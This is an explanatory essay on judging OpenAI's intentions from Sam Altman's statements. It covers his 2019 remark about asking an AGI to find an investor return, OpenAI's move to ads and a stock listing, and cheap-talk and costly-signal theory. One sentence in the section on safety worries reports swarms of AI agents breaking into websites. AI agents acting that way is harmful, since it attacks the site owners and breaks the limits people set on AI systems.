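# Sam Altman's statements on business models and AGI, and how to weigh them against OpenAI's conduct

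## Sam Altman, OpenAI and the question of its intentions

OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It now sells subscriptions, advertising and access to its AI models through a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Sam Altman, one of its founders, has been its chief executive since 2019. That year he said that OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue and would one day ask a sufficiently capable AI to find a way to earn its investors a return. In June 2026 the company filed draft papers for a stock-market listing. Outsiders who want to know what OpenAI plans to do next have often had little to rely on except Altman's statements.

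Altman first co-chaired the nonprofit with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. OpenAI (2015) announced the venture in December of that year, promising research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and listing pledges of $1 billion from Altman, Musk and other backers. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, which funds startups. He gave up that post in 2019 to run OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft teams up with OpenAI in new $1B artificial intelligence partnership* (2019). The nonprofit's board removed him in November 2023, but he soon returned. He now sits on the board of the business and on the board of the foundation, alongside seven foundation directors whom OpenAI's *Our structure* lists as independent.

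Much of what Altman has said about OpenAI's future depends on artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The company's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This test is economic, but it also requires autonomy, so a system that needed constant human help would fail it however capable it was.

OpenAI has also described AGI in other ways. In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans". VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence* loosened the wording further, dropping the economic test and describing AGI as outperforming humans "at most tasks". An AI with expert command of physics,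 law and musicology might meet the July 2019 definition and still be unable to do most jobs, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive means little until one knows which definition the speaker was using. The term has also become somewhat less prominent at OpenAI. The new company principles Altman published in April 2026 focused less on a future AGI than the charter had, and more on the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

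OpenAI needs so much money mainly for compute, the chips and data-center capacity on which companies train and run AI models. In 2015, its founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of their $1 billion over the next few years. By March 2019, they had concluded that the most impressive AI systems also used the most computing power, and OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff.

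That raised the question of a business model, which is a plan for what an organisation will sell, to whom and at what price, so that it earns more than it spends. A laboratory funded by donations can do without one for a while. Strictly speaking, OpenAI still lacks one that works. It has plenty of customers, but O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported for the Associated Press that it has been losing more money than it makes.

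### From donations to sales

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| December 2015 | OpenAI starts as a nonprofit |
| March 2019 | The nonprofit sets up a "capped-profit" company to attract investors |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| June 2020 | OpenAI launches its first commercial product, an API |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, free of charge |
| February 2023 | OpenAI adds a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription |
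| October 2025 | The for-profit arm becomes a public benefit corporation |
| January 2026 | OpenAI announces a test of advertising in ChatGPT |
| June 2026 | OpenAI discloses a confidential filing for a stock listing |

In March 2019, OpenAI was a hybrid company in which investors could earn up to a fixed limit and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. It had around 100 employees and nothing to sell. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it hoped to work out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Altman said something similar aloud that year, and whatever his tone, the company also put the idea in writing.

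OpenAI began commercializing its models before it had built AGI. In 2020 it announced an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to an OpenAI model and get text back. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the product would begin with a free two-month trial for selected users, so it did not bring in money at once. OpenAI (2020) said it was going commercial because sales would help pay for its research and because watching customers would teach it what goes wrong when people use AI systems.

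ChatGPT followed a similar path. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a free "research preview" to gather feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted an account of the launch in which some employees ran a betting pool on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and a million people tried it within five days. Two months after the launch, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) announced a charge for faster and more reliable access, partly, the company wrote, to help keep the free version going. The product that became OpenAI's best known seems to have surprised many of its staff. An office pool is slight evidence, but it fits badly with the idea that the company had planned a consumer business all along.

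In 2025, OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Its investors hold ordinary shares.

### Who wants to know, and why they listen to Altman

Investors have the most obvious interest. When the reorganisation closed, according to OpenAI, the foundation held 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The price of those shares has risen quickly. O'Brien gave the company's valuation as $852 billion in June 2026, and five months later Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered both targets when demand fell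 short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Anyone paying such prices is betting on earnings that are years away and on OpenAI's willingness to pursue them.

For users, the question is how advertising might change ChatGPT. OpenAI's January plan was to show ads to Americans on the free version and on an $8-a-month subscription. According to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, OpenAI would label the ads, separate them from ChatGPT's answers and keep them away from sensitive subjects such as mental health. How long OpenAI keeps these promises will depend partly on how much it comes to need the money.

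OpenAI grew out of a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, spent nearly a year in talks with the company before it completed the reorganisation. A listing also involves the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises US stock markets.

People who worry about advanced AI itself care about the money mainly because pursuing it could make OpenAI less cautious. OpenAI pledged in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. That pledge matters only if the company would honour it even when doing so badly hurt its business. By September 2026 the worry had become more concrete. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, described alarm over swarms of AI agents that had broken into websites, and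 the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, formerly at OpenAI, who accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Altman told the same magazine, Fortune, that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so that it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business". If he meant that, and could persuade the company to agree, OpenAI might hold back a model that it could profitably sell.

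All these groups have little evidence to work from. OpenAI does not yet have to publish audited accounts, as companies with shares on a US exchange must. As of June 2026, O'Brien wrote, it had not publicly disclosed how much it was making or when it planned to turn a profit. The draft listing document would presumably show how much it was making, but OpenAI submitted it confidentially, and Gizmodo's *‘We Expect It to Leak, So We’re Just Announcing It’* pointed out that the public could not read it.

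OpenAI's nonprofit files a public tax return, Form 990, each year. Fortune (2026) reviewed nine of these returns and found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times, with the last version dropping every reference to safety. The returns are useful for tracking the mission but much less so for tracking the business's sales. Leaks add a little financial detail, such as the projected loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026 in internal documents obtained by the news site The Information. Other executives, including finance chief Sarah Friar, also speak publicly, but outsiders trying to tell where the company is heading rely mostly on Altman's interviews and on his remarks to staff when those reach the press.

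### A leader's intention and a company's

A company has no mind, but its intention can be defined in a checkable way as the course that the people with authority over its money, models and contracts have settled on and are able to carry out. Altman is the most prominent of those people at OpenAI, but his own intention is separate from the company's. It is easy to confuse what Altman wants, what he expects, what the company plans, and what its contracts and board will allow.

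Altman's preferences don't always match OpenAI's plans, as its move into advertising shows. In 2024 he called the mixture of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and said he hated it as an aesthetic choice, but OpenAI announced an ad test in January 2026. The NYU Stern Center linked the decision to the projected loss. Friar gave another reason, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos. She said the company's mission was to benefit humanity, not only people who can pay. Both reasons could be true. Anyone who had treated Altman's distaste as company policy would have wrongly predicted that OpenAI would stay out of advertising in 2026. That doesn't mean he was lying in 2024, since people sometimes approve things they dislike when they need the money.

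A sincere expectation can still prove wrong. On June 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) stated that the company had not decided when to list and that "it may be a while". Two days later, PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026) reported that Altman had told employees to expect an initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public, within a year. Both statements can be true, because the first was about what the company had decided and the second was about what Altman thought likely. In September Altman ruled out 2026, and by December the reported date was the first half of 2027, which could still fall within the year he had mentioned.

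Company plans are firmer than either, though they change too. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it would license its technology instead. Less than eleven months later it launched a product, the API. It did also license its technology as planned, giving Microsoft a license to GPT-3, its large language model of the time, in September 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). In this case, the official announcement was a fair guide to what OpenAI would do but a poor one to what it would refrain from doing.

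Contracts and boards can stop a plan that a chief executive wants and expects to carry out. The 2019 deal made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so while that term stood, Altman needed Microsoft's consent to rent compute elsewhere. The nonprofit was a bigger obstacle. Altman's goal, announced in 2024, was to separate the business from it. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* that the company gave this up in May 2025 and that the nonprofit kept control. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that he had got only partway to his goal.

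The foundation has considerable formal powers. It appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. Even Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the reorganisation, found in its *November update* that the foundation could halt the release of a model, and that directors had to put the mission ahead of shareholders when deciding on safety and security. It is harder to tell how much these powers restrain Altman in practice. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so they mostly oversee themselves. The board dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not prevent his return.

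Altman's wishes are still evidence about what OpenAI will do, because he helps to shape its plans, speaks for the company when it raises money and has a vote on both boards. They are weaker evidence where a contract, a shortage of cash or a majority of directors stands in the way.

Judging OpenAI's intentions from Altman's words therefore starts with establishing exactly what he said, when and in what setting. The next step is to sort his statements by how far they bind him, since an aside in an interview is easier to abandon than a signed agreement. Private records and sworn testimony can then show whether he said the same thing in private, and the company's legal documents show what he and his investors had agreed to. Promises about products should be compared with the products, and claims about money with spending, revenue and the listing papers. His forecasts of AGI can be scored like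 anyone else's. Cases in which safety and business conflicted and OpenAI put one ahead of the other are probably the most informative, but they are also the hardest to find. It also helps to know how often AI companies and other firms keep their public commitments, because a broken promise is weaker evidence about OpenAI if most companies would have broken it too. The last step is to combine the evidence into a judgement, weighting each piece by how much more likely it would be if the intention were real than if it were not.

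## Establishing what was said about asking an AGI for a business model

The 2019 remark is a good first exercise because there is a recording of it and small changes in the wording alter what Altman told investors to expect.

### The question and the answer

In the spring of 2019 the technology journalist Connie Loizos interviewed Altman before a live audience for StrictlyVC, a newsletter about venture capital. *AI Generated Business* (2024), a report by the journalist Brian Merchant for the AI Now Institute, quotes the exchange from a 53-minute YouTube video dated May 18, 2019.

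Loizos told Altman that OpenAI was "so amorphous" but still a business, and asked how it was going to work. She suggested that it might license its technology or customise algorithms for paying clients. Altman took up neither suggestion and replied, "The honest answer is that we have no idea." He said OpenAI had never made any revenue, had "no current plans to make revenue" and did not know how it might one day earn some. It had, however, made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built "this sort of generally intelligent system", it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return for you".

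The audience laughed. Altman said it did sound like an episode of *Silicon Valley*, the television comedy about startups, and that they could laugh. "But it is what I actually believe is gonna happen," he added.

Altman said this about two months after OpenAI announced its capped-profit company and about two months before Microsoft invested. StrictlyVC described the interview as an extended conversation about his work, OpenAI's mission and some of the criticisms of the company. He was not there to present a business plan.

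A "soft" promise is presumably one that investors could not enforce. "No current plans" covered only the present, so OpenAI could have started selling something the next month without making the statement false. Altman's closing line is bolder than the rest because he told the audience that he expected this to happen, not just that OpenAI would try asking the system.

### What shorter versions lose

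Loizos herself shortened the remark when she interviewed Altman again in January 2023. According to the machine transcript in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), she read the promise back to him and kept the word "soft", but left out his earlier admission that OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue. She also gave his last line as "it is actually what I believe", without the words that made it a forecast.

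Merchant's transcription is fuller, but a little later in his report he too loosened the wording, describing a technology so powerful that "you could simply ask it how to make more money, and it would oblige". This version leaves out the investors and the word "soft", which qualified the promise to them. A reader who doesn't know about the investors could take the remark for banter with a journalist, when Altman was describing something OpenAI had already told the people funding it. A reader who knows about the investors but not the word "soft" could think that OpenAI had guaranteed them a return.

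Transcribers also add things. Merchant put the promise inside its own quotation marks, as if Altman were reciting a line he had used before. That is a reasonable way to hear it, but it is Merchant's interpretation, and the video is a better source for Altman's tone.

### A joke, a belief, a pitch or an admission

Altman probably meant the remark seriously, even if he enjoyed how absurd it sounded. The room laughed, and he compared his own plan to a sitcom, but he then told the audience that he meant it. OpenAI had put much the same idea in writing two months earlier, and when Loizos gave him an easy chance to laugh the remark off in 2023, he defended it.

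Altman was probably sincere. Merchant, who is generally suspicious of OpenAI's motives, saw "no reason to doubt that Altman was answering earnestly". In his view, OpenAI had no business model, and its leaders believed that AGI would make the company profitable once they had built it.

The evidence that OpenAI lacked a plan is also good, and some of it comes from years later. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, Altman wrote on Twitter that he would "have to monetize it somehow at some point", as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI had been selling access to its models for some time by then, but Altman still did not seem to know how it would charge for ChatGPT.

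The statement was also a fundraising pitch in one sense, since Altman was describing a promise to investors. It seems a strange pitch, though, because it begins by saying that there was no business plan, which a founder raising money has most reason to avoid admitting. Merchant argues that low interest rates had accustomed investors to backing scale and grandeur without a sound plan, so having none did little harm. The timing fits only loosely, because by Merchant's own account the Federal Reserve had begun raising rates in December 2015. Still, investors' habits could have outlasted the low rates that formed them.

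Merchant argues more broadly that talk of AGI helped OpenAI commercially by attracting investment, customers and recruits, whether or not the people talking believed it. He points out that OpenAI tended to use the term at important moments in its fundraising. The Microsoft deal of July 2019 is a good example, because OpenAI put AGI in the headline of the announcement. The 2018 charter is a weaker example. Merchant places it "just before" the move to a for-profit structure, but it came eleven months earlier. The pattern also has an innocent explanation, since a company founded to build AGI would mention it when asking for money even if it were sincere. Merchant also overstates his case when he writes that OpenAI had no business model at all before the image generator DALL-E and ChatGPT. The API and the GPT-3 license to Microsoft came before both.

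Altman therefore seems to have been stating a sincere belief and admitting a gap in OpenAI's business plans, and he had also used the belief to raise money. These three readings are compatible, and only the reading that he was joking has to be rejected.

There is a good case in Altman's favour. He admitted to a public audience that OpenAI had no revenue plan, which was unflattering and true, when he could have invented one. Any detailed plan from 2019 would probably have been fiction, given how badly OpenAI's own staff later misjudged the demand for ChatGPT. He also called the promise to investors soft, so those who heard it in those words had some warning. But his candour about the missing plan does not make the part of his answer about AGI any more likely to come true.

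### The argument behind the remark

To get from a generally intelligent system to a return for investors, Altman needed at least five things to be true:

1. OpenAI will build such a system.
2. It will find enough money to keep going until then.
3. The system will find a way to earn money that OpenAI's own staff have not found.
4. OpenAI will keep enough of the resulting value to pay its investors.
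5. Whoever controls the system will ask for advice that serves investors, and will follow it.

A chain of steps like this is less likely to hold than it seems. If each step had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the chance of all five holding would be about 33%. The 80% is arbitrary, and it is too high for some of the steps.

Whether OpenAI would build AGI was already in dispute in 2019. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, noted that several AI experts thought it was at least decades away. If OpenAI does succeed, it nearly follows from the charter's definition that the system could help to find a business. Devising one is economically valuable work, and the charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most such work, though business strategy could be an exception.

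The step from creating value to keeping it is harder. Suppose the system designs a battery that costs $60 to make and works as well as one that now sells for $100. If OpenAI alone has the design, it can charge just under $100 and keep nearly $40 on each battery. If a rival's system finds an equally good design, the two companies will undercut each other until the price is close to $60, and buyers will get almost all the benefit. The battery is just as useful in both cases, but investors in OpenAI profit from it only in the first.

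The economist Tyler Cowen gave Altman a real example in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, October 2025). Cowen had used GPT-5 on a summer trip through France and Spain to find every hotel but the first and almost every meal, and OpenAI had earned nothing from the bookings. He expected that OpenAI would struggle to earn money from them even if it tried, because a traveller could get the recommendation from an expensive model and then book through a cheaper service, so OpenAI could charge no more commission than the cheapest service did.

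Altman has said he hopes for conditions that would make it hard for OpenAI to keep the value. In 2023, Loizos asked him whether he worried that AI would become a commodity, which buyers choose on price alone. He said that to some degree he hoped it would. He wanted several AGIs in the world, so that people would have a choice of viewpoints and nobody would become too powerful. That may well be better for everyone else, but each of those AGIs could give its owner the same business advice.

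Altman answered this in 2023 by saying that OpenAI would build "a fine business" even if competition pushed down the price per token, the small chunk of text by which AI companies charge, and that the profit cap spared it from having to capture "all of the infinite dollars out there". The point about the cap was fair while the cap existed, because OpenAI needed only enough to pay investors up to their limit. It no longer applied after 2025, when OpenAI's investors received ordinary shares. Altman gave a better answer in his conversation with Cowen, where he said he wanted to "discover new science and figure out a way to monetize that", by a method open only to the company with the smartest model. Six years after the StrictlyVC interview, he still had to work out how to make the money. The plan could work, but only if OpenAI keeps its lead over its rivals long enough to turn discoveries into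 sales.

Even good advice might not favour investors. OpenAI's charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and an AGI that followed this duty might recommend giving a cure away or selling it at cost. In 2023 Altman described an AI that follows its user's written values within broad limits set by society. Such a system would presumably look for an investment return if its user asked for one. Someone at OpenAI would then have to choose what to ask and decide how much humanity should give up for the sake of shareholders, because the system could not settle that trade-off without first being told the answer.

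OpenAI also needed money before it had AGI. In a 2024 account that Merchant quotes, the company wrote that its leaders had concluded in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. So Altman had known about this problem for two years when he spoke with Loizos, and a future AGI could not help him raise the money needed to build it.

### Microsoft's billion and the API

OpenAI's practical answer was a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July 2019. Vanian reported that Altman said in October 2019 that the investment was cash, not merely credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Some of it would probably still return to Microsoft, OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Altman did not think $1 billion would be enough, and said OpenAI would need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". For comparison, Vanian cited the charity United Way, which says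 it raises $4.6 billion a year.

OpenAI planned to license "pre-AGI" technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them, so Microsoft could get a return on its investment before AGI was built. (The two companies' contracts came to treat AGI itself differently.) This was already a modest business model, in which OpenAI would sell the technology it produced along the way and spend the proceeds on the next, more powerful version.

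Licensing was also one of the two ideas Loizos had put to Altman in May. He could have been telling the truth when he said OpenAI had no current plans, if the Microsoft terms took shape afterwards or he thought of licensing as a stopgap. But two months is a short time to arrange a billion-dollar investment. If the two companies were already discussing a license when he spoke, his answer was at best incomplete. Dated messages between them could settle the matter, unlike the public sequence of events.

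The API followed in June 2020. OpenAI's official reasons were to fund research and learn from customers, but Altman later gave another. In 2025, according to Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, he said that OpenAI had released an API instead of a product "because we couldn't figure out what to build", and had hoped that somebody else would. Most of the world ignored it. Some startup founders were excited, but Altman could remember only a few companies that built real businesses on it. His explanation doesn't contradict the official reasons, but it makes the API look less like a strategy for funding research and more like a way to find out what the technology was good for.

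He had given a similar account in 2023, when Loizos read his old promise back to him. "In some sense that's what's happening," he said. He explained that OpenAI had built a system people could talk to but could not work out how to make money from it. It then released the system through an API, and other people found uses for it by playing with it. He conceded that this was "not quite" the same as asking the system how to make money and being told.

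Altman's 2019 prediction was not very close to what happened. He had predicted that an AGI would work out the business model, but by his own later account, customers did. Even they did not come up with ChatGPT, the most important product in OpenAI's history. Earlier in the same interview, Altman explained that the model behind it had been available through the API for about ten months. OpenAI had kept urging customers to build a chat product with it, but nobody quite did, so OpenAI's staff built one themselves, with no AGI to ask. When Loizos asked about revenue that January, Altman said there was "not much".

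### Later versions of the answer

By October 2025 Altman was imagining a far larger job for an AI than advising on revenue. When Cowen asked how to reorganise a whole institution around a future model, Altman replied "shame on me" if OpenAI did not become the first big company with an AI chief executive. Cowen suggested he must mean only parts of the company, but Altman said he meant all of it. He expected AIs to be mostly running a substantial division of OpenAI within a "small single-digit number of years".

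In July 2026 he appeared to change his mind. The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* relayed a Business Insider report on his appearance on another podcast, *Invest Like the Best*. He said there that people wanted to know about the person responsible for a company's decisions and "don't really want an AI CEO". The Next Web presented him as having completely reversed a recent wish to give his job to an AI.

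The transcript of the earlier conversation makes the change look smaller. Altman made the first remark at a live recording on October 17, not in November as The Next Web reported. He called the AI chief executive a "thought experiment" for working out how to organise the company, though he also said that an AI would clearly someday do his job much better than he could. He said he might stay on for the public side of the job. He also said that people trust other people far more than they trust AI, even where this is irrational, and that society might take a long time to get comfortable with an AI chief executive. By 2026 he was treating that preference as a reason not to have one, where in 2025 he had treated it as a cause of delay.

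His view of what AI can do seems to have changed more. In October 2025 he thought AI might be "pretty good pretty soon" at making most decisions. In July 2026 he spoke of a kind of human judgement "that AIs seem to really deeply struggle with". If that includes business judgement, his remark counts against the 2019 promise more than any public dislike of AI bosses does, because OpenAI could take an AI's advice on earning a return without making it a boss. But Altman was describing the systems of 2026, and the promise was about a more capable system that might come later.

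Altman still believed, as he had said in 2019, that advanced AI would eventually bring in the most money, but he no longer presented this as the whole plan. In the same conversation, he told Cowen that people had asked why OpenAI bothered with ChatGPT when it could build AGI, use it to cure diseases or achieve nuclear fusion, and license the results. He called this "not an unfair question" and said such work would probably be OpenAI's most important and most profitable in the end. But he thought the world would improve more if everyone had a superintelligence to use, and he was happy for OpenAI to do some things that did not make the most money possible.

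In April 2026 Altman described OpenAI's business without mentioning AGI. He and co-founder Greg Brockman appeared on the technology podcast Core Memory, in an episode that *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (Core Memory, 2026) dates to April 21. *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter*, a summary of the episode in the newsletter The AI Corner, quotes Altman as calling the business "extremely simple". OpenAI rents or buys compute, "and then we resell it at a margin". He said the business could keep growing as long as the margin was positive, because demand was unlimited.

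The podcast's page confirms that the interview took place and lists many of its subjects, but it has no transcript. The newsletter is therefore the source for the exact words, and it may have trimmed them, so it is safer to check the episode before relying on a single phrase. If the quotation is accurate, it is close to the answer Loizos was looking for in 2019, because it names something that OpenAI sells and explains how a sale could make money.

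It is still too simple. Suppose OpenAI spends $3 on compute to answer customers' requests and charges them $5. The remaining $2 has to cover staff and training the next model, and if those cost $4, the company loses $2 despite its positive margin. Cowen raised this problem six months earlier, when he asked how small commissions could pay for making the smartest model. Growth solves it only if staff and training costs rise more slowly than the income from sales and customers will buy the extra compute for more than OpenAI pays for it.

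## Sorting statements by how far they bind the speaker

An auditor could check Altman's description of OpenAI as a company that buys compute and resells it at a margin, but nobody could check his 2019 belief that an AGI would find a way to earn investors a return, because it concerned a system OpenAI had not yet built. Before comparing a statement with OpenAI's conduct, a reader has to decide what conduct would count against it.

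### Six kinds of statement

Most of what a chief executive tells outsiders is a report of fact, a forecast, a preference, a plan, a promise or sales talk.

A statement of fact describes how things are or were, and one reliable record to the contrary is enough to refute it. Later changes don't refute it, so Altman's 2019 remark that OpenAI had never made any revenue isn't false just because the company earned revenue afterward.

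Later events show whether a forecast was right, but not whether the speaker believed it. The only evidence of insincerity is behaviour that makes no sense unless the speaker expected something else, such as a chief executive quietly cancelling data centers while predicting soaring demand for compute.

Preferences are harder to contradict, as OpenAI's move into advertising showed. The clearest contradiction is when the speaker had a free choice and still went against his stated preference. A plan is what the company intends at the moment, and the company may drop it when circumstances change. Evidence that the company had already decided on something else would contradict a stated plan.

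A promise entitles the listener to hold the speaker to it. Acting against it counts as a contradiction even if the speaker has good reasons, unless the promise allowed for them. Sales talk is so vague that hardly any conduct would contradict it.

One sentence can contain both a report and a promise. In May 2024 Altman responded to reports that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if they criticised the company. In a post quoted by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, he reported that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and promised that it would not do so to people who refused to sign an exit agreement ("nor will we do that").

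The table adds four other remarks. Two have already come up: his dislike of mixing ads with AI and his forecast that AIs would soon run a division of OpenAI. The third is from early 2025, when Altman said OpenAI would release its GPT-5 model within months, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The fourth comes from The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), a Bloomberg story in which a reporter asked how he would prevent another breakdown in communication with his board.

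| Altman's statement | Kind | What would contradict it | What would not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI has "never clawed back" vested equity (2024) | Report of fact | One case in which it took the shares | A contract that allowed it to |
| "nor will we do that" (2024) | Promise | Taking shares from a leaver who refused to sign | Pressing leavers to keep quiet in some other way |
| AIs will mostly run a division of OpenAI within a few years (2025) | Forecast | No such division by the early 2030s | A human chief executive above it |
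| Ads combined with AI are "uniquely unsettling" (2024) | Preference | Pushing for ads when OpenAI had no need of the money | Accepting ads to cover losses |
| GPT-5 will come out within months (2025) | Plan | An existing decision to hold it back | A delay after a failed test |
| "good communication is a super important thing" (2023) | Sales talk | Almost nothing | Communicating badly |

The equity post shows why the exact wording matters. Altman admitted that OpenAI's documents had contained a term about taking equity back, but that is consistent with OpenAI never having used it. The case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, is harder. According to Hetzner, he gave up his equity so that the exit agreement would not bind him. Whether that contradicts Altman depends on what happened to the shares. Someone who surrenders shares because a contract threatens to take them suffers much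 the same loss, but "clawed back" may not describe it.

The setting also affects how far a statement binds the speaker. In May 2026, Altman testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Musk's lawyer asked him whether he was completely trustworthy. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he replied, "I believe so." Lying under oath is a crime, so the setting was about as binding as any could be. But his answer was nearly impossible to refute, because he gave only his opinion of himself.

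### Why cheap talk is worth something

Altman gave up nothing by making most of these remarks. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and the standard account of when to believe them is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In its model, one person knows something and sends a message about it without giving anything up, and another hears the message and makes a decision that affects them both.

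A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple case, restated here in terms of money. Suppose a product deserves an investment of between nothing and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. The chief executive knows the right amount. The investor doesn't, but wants to invest exactly that much. The chief executive always wants $10 million more, and the investor knows this. Each considers an investment above their preferred amount as bad as one equally far below it.

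The chief executive can't credibly name the exact amount. If the investor believed such figures, a chief executive whose product warranted $50 million would say $60 million. The investor would learn to subtract $10 million, the chief executive would add another $10 million, and before long the investor could learn nothing from the figures.

A less precise message can work. Suppose the chief executive says "weak" if the right amount is below $30 million and "strong" if it is above. An investor who hears "weak" puts in $15 million, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "strong" puts in $65 million. If a product deserves $29 million and the chief executive wants $39 million, the truth brings in $24 million less than he wants, but a lie would bring in $26 million more, so he tells the truth. At $31 million the comparison reverses, and he truthfully says "strong".

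In general, if *b* is the gap between what the two people want, as a share of the whole range, the cutoff lies at ½ − 2*b*. A gap of 0.1 gives the cutoff of 0.3 used here. If the gap shrinks to 0.05, the chief executive can credibly use three grades, with cutoffs at about $13 million and $47 million. If it is 0.25 or more, even two grades aren't credible, and a sensible investor ignores whatever the chief executive says. Sobel and Crawford proved a more general version, in which the listener learns more from talk as the two sides' interests get closer.

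In the example, bad news is also more precise than good news. "Weak" narrows the amount to a range $30 million wide, while "strong" narrows it only to a range $70 million wide. This is a reason to give substantial weight to Altman's 2019 admission that OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue, and to treat his optimistic remarks as a sign of direction at most.

The model fits Altman only loosely, though. In the model, the listener knows the speaker's bias, but outsiders can only guess at Altman's. He also speaks to investors, employees, regulators and customers at once, and a boast that attracts one group may alarm another. And he has to deal with most of them again, which gives him a reason to be honest that is missing from a model of a single conversation.

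Signals that anyone can easily send can lose their value over time. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes online job platforms that let freelancers mark how many hours a week they were available. At first the marker was reliable, and workers who claimed to be available got more invitations and contracts. Researchers later found that 88.6% of workers had marked themselves as available for 30 hours or more, however busy they were, and that those workers accepted invitations barely more often than the rest. A statement that a company takes AI safety seriously has probably lost its value in the same way, since any company can make it.

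### Costly signals

A speaker who wants more trust than this has to put something at stake. In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. They wrote it for CSET, whose full name is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A costly signal, in their definition, is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down. They distinguish four kinds:

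- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. OpenAI did this when it pledged in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender pays at the start and can't recover. OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and could not get the staff time back.
- Installment costs fall due later, and keep falling due for as long as the sender keeps to the commitment. Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded, gave up possible sales for every month that it held back its chatbot Claude in 2022.
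- Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can earn some of them back. Anthropic pays for research into how its models work internally, and may recover part of the money if the research makes its products more reliable.

The definition fits tying hands best. Money a company has spent on testing is gone whether or not the company keeps its word, so the spending is evidence of what the company wanted at the time but does little to bind it afterwards.

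A signal is informative only if it costs an insincere sender more than a sincere one. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture uses this condition to explain why employers can infer something about ability from a degree. Suppose that publishing its safety tests would cost a careful company $10 million and a careless one $100 million, because the careless one would have embarrassing results to explain. If a reputation for care is worth $50 million, only the careful company will publish. If the reputation becomes worth $200 million, both will publish, and outsiders can no longer tell them apart by whether they published.

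### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the delay of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* is mostly about governments, but one of its case studies compares OpenAI with Anthropic. Toner was then on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI.

The OpenAI half concerns the system card for GPT-4, which described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner reported that researchers had received the card well, but they thought it less successful as a wider signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI saw no need for equally detailed safety tests of ChatGPT, presumably because it ran on a model that customers already had. But the launch alarmed competitors, who tried to speed up or bypass their own safety and ethics reviews. Google created a "green lane" for faster releases.

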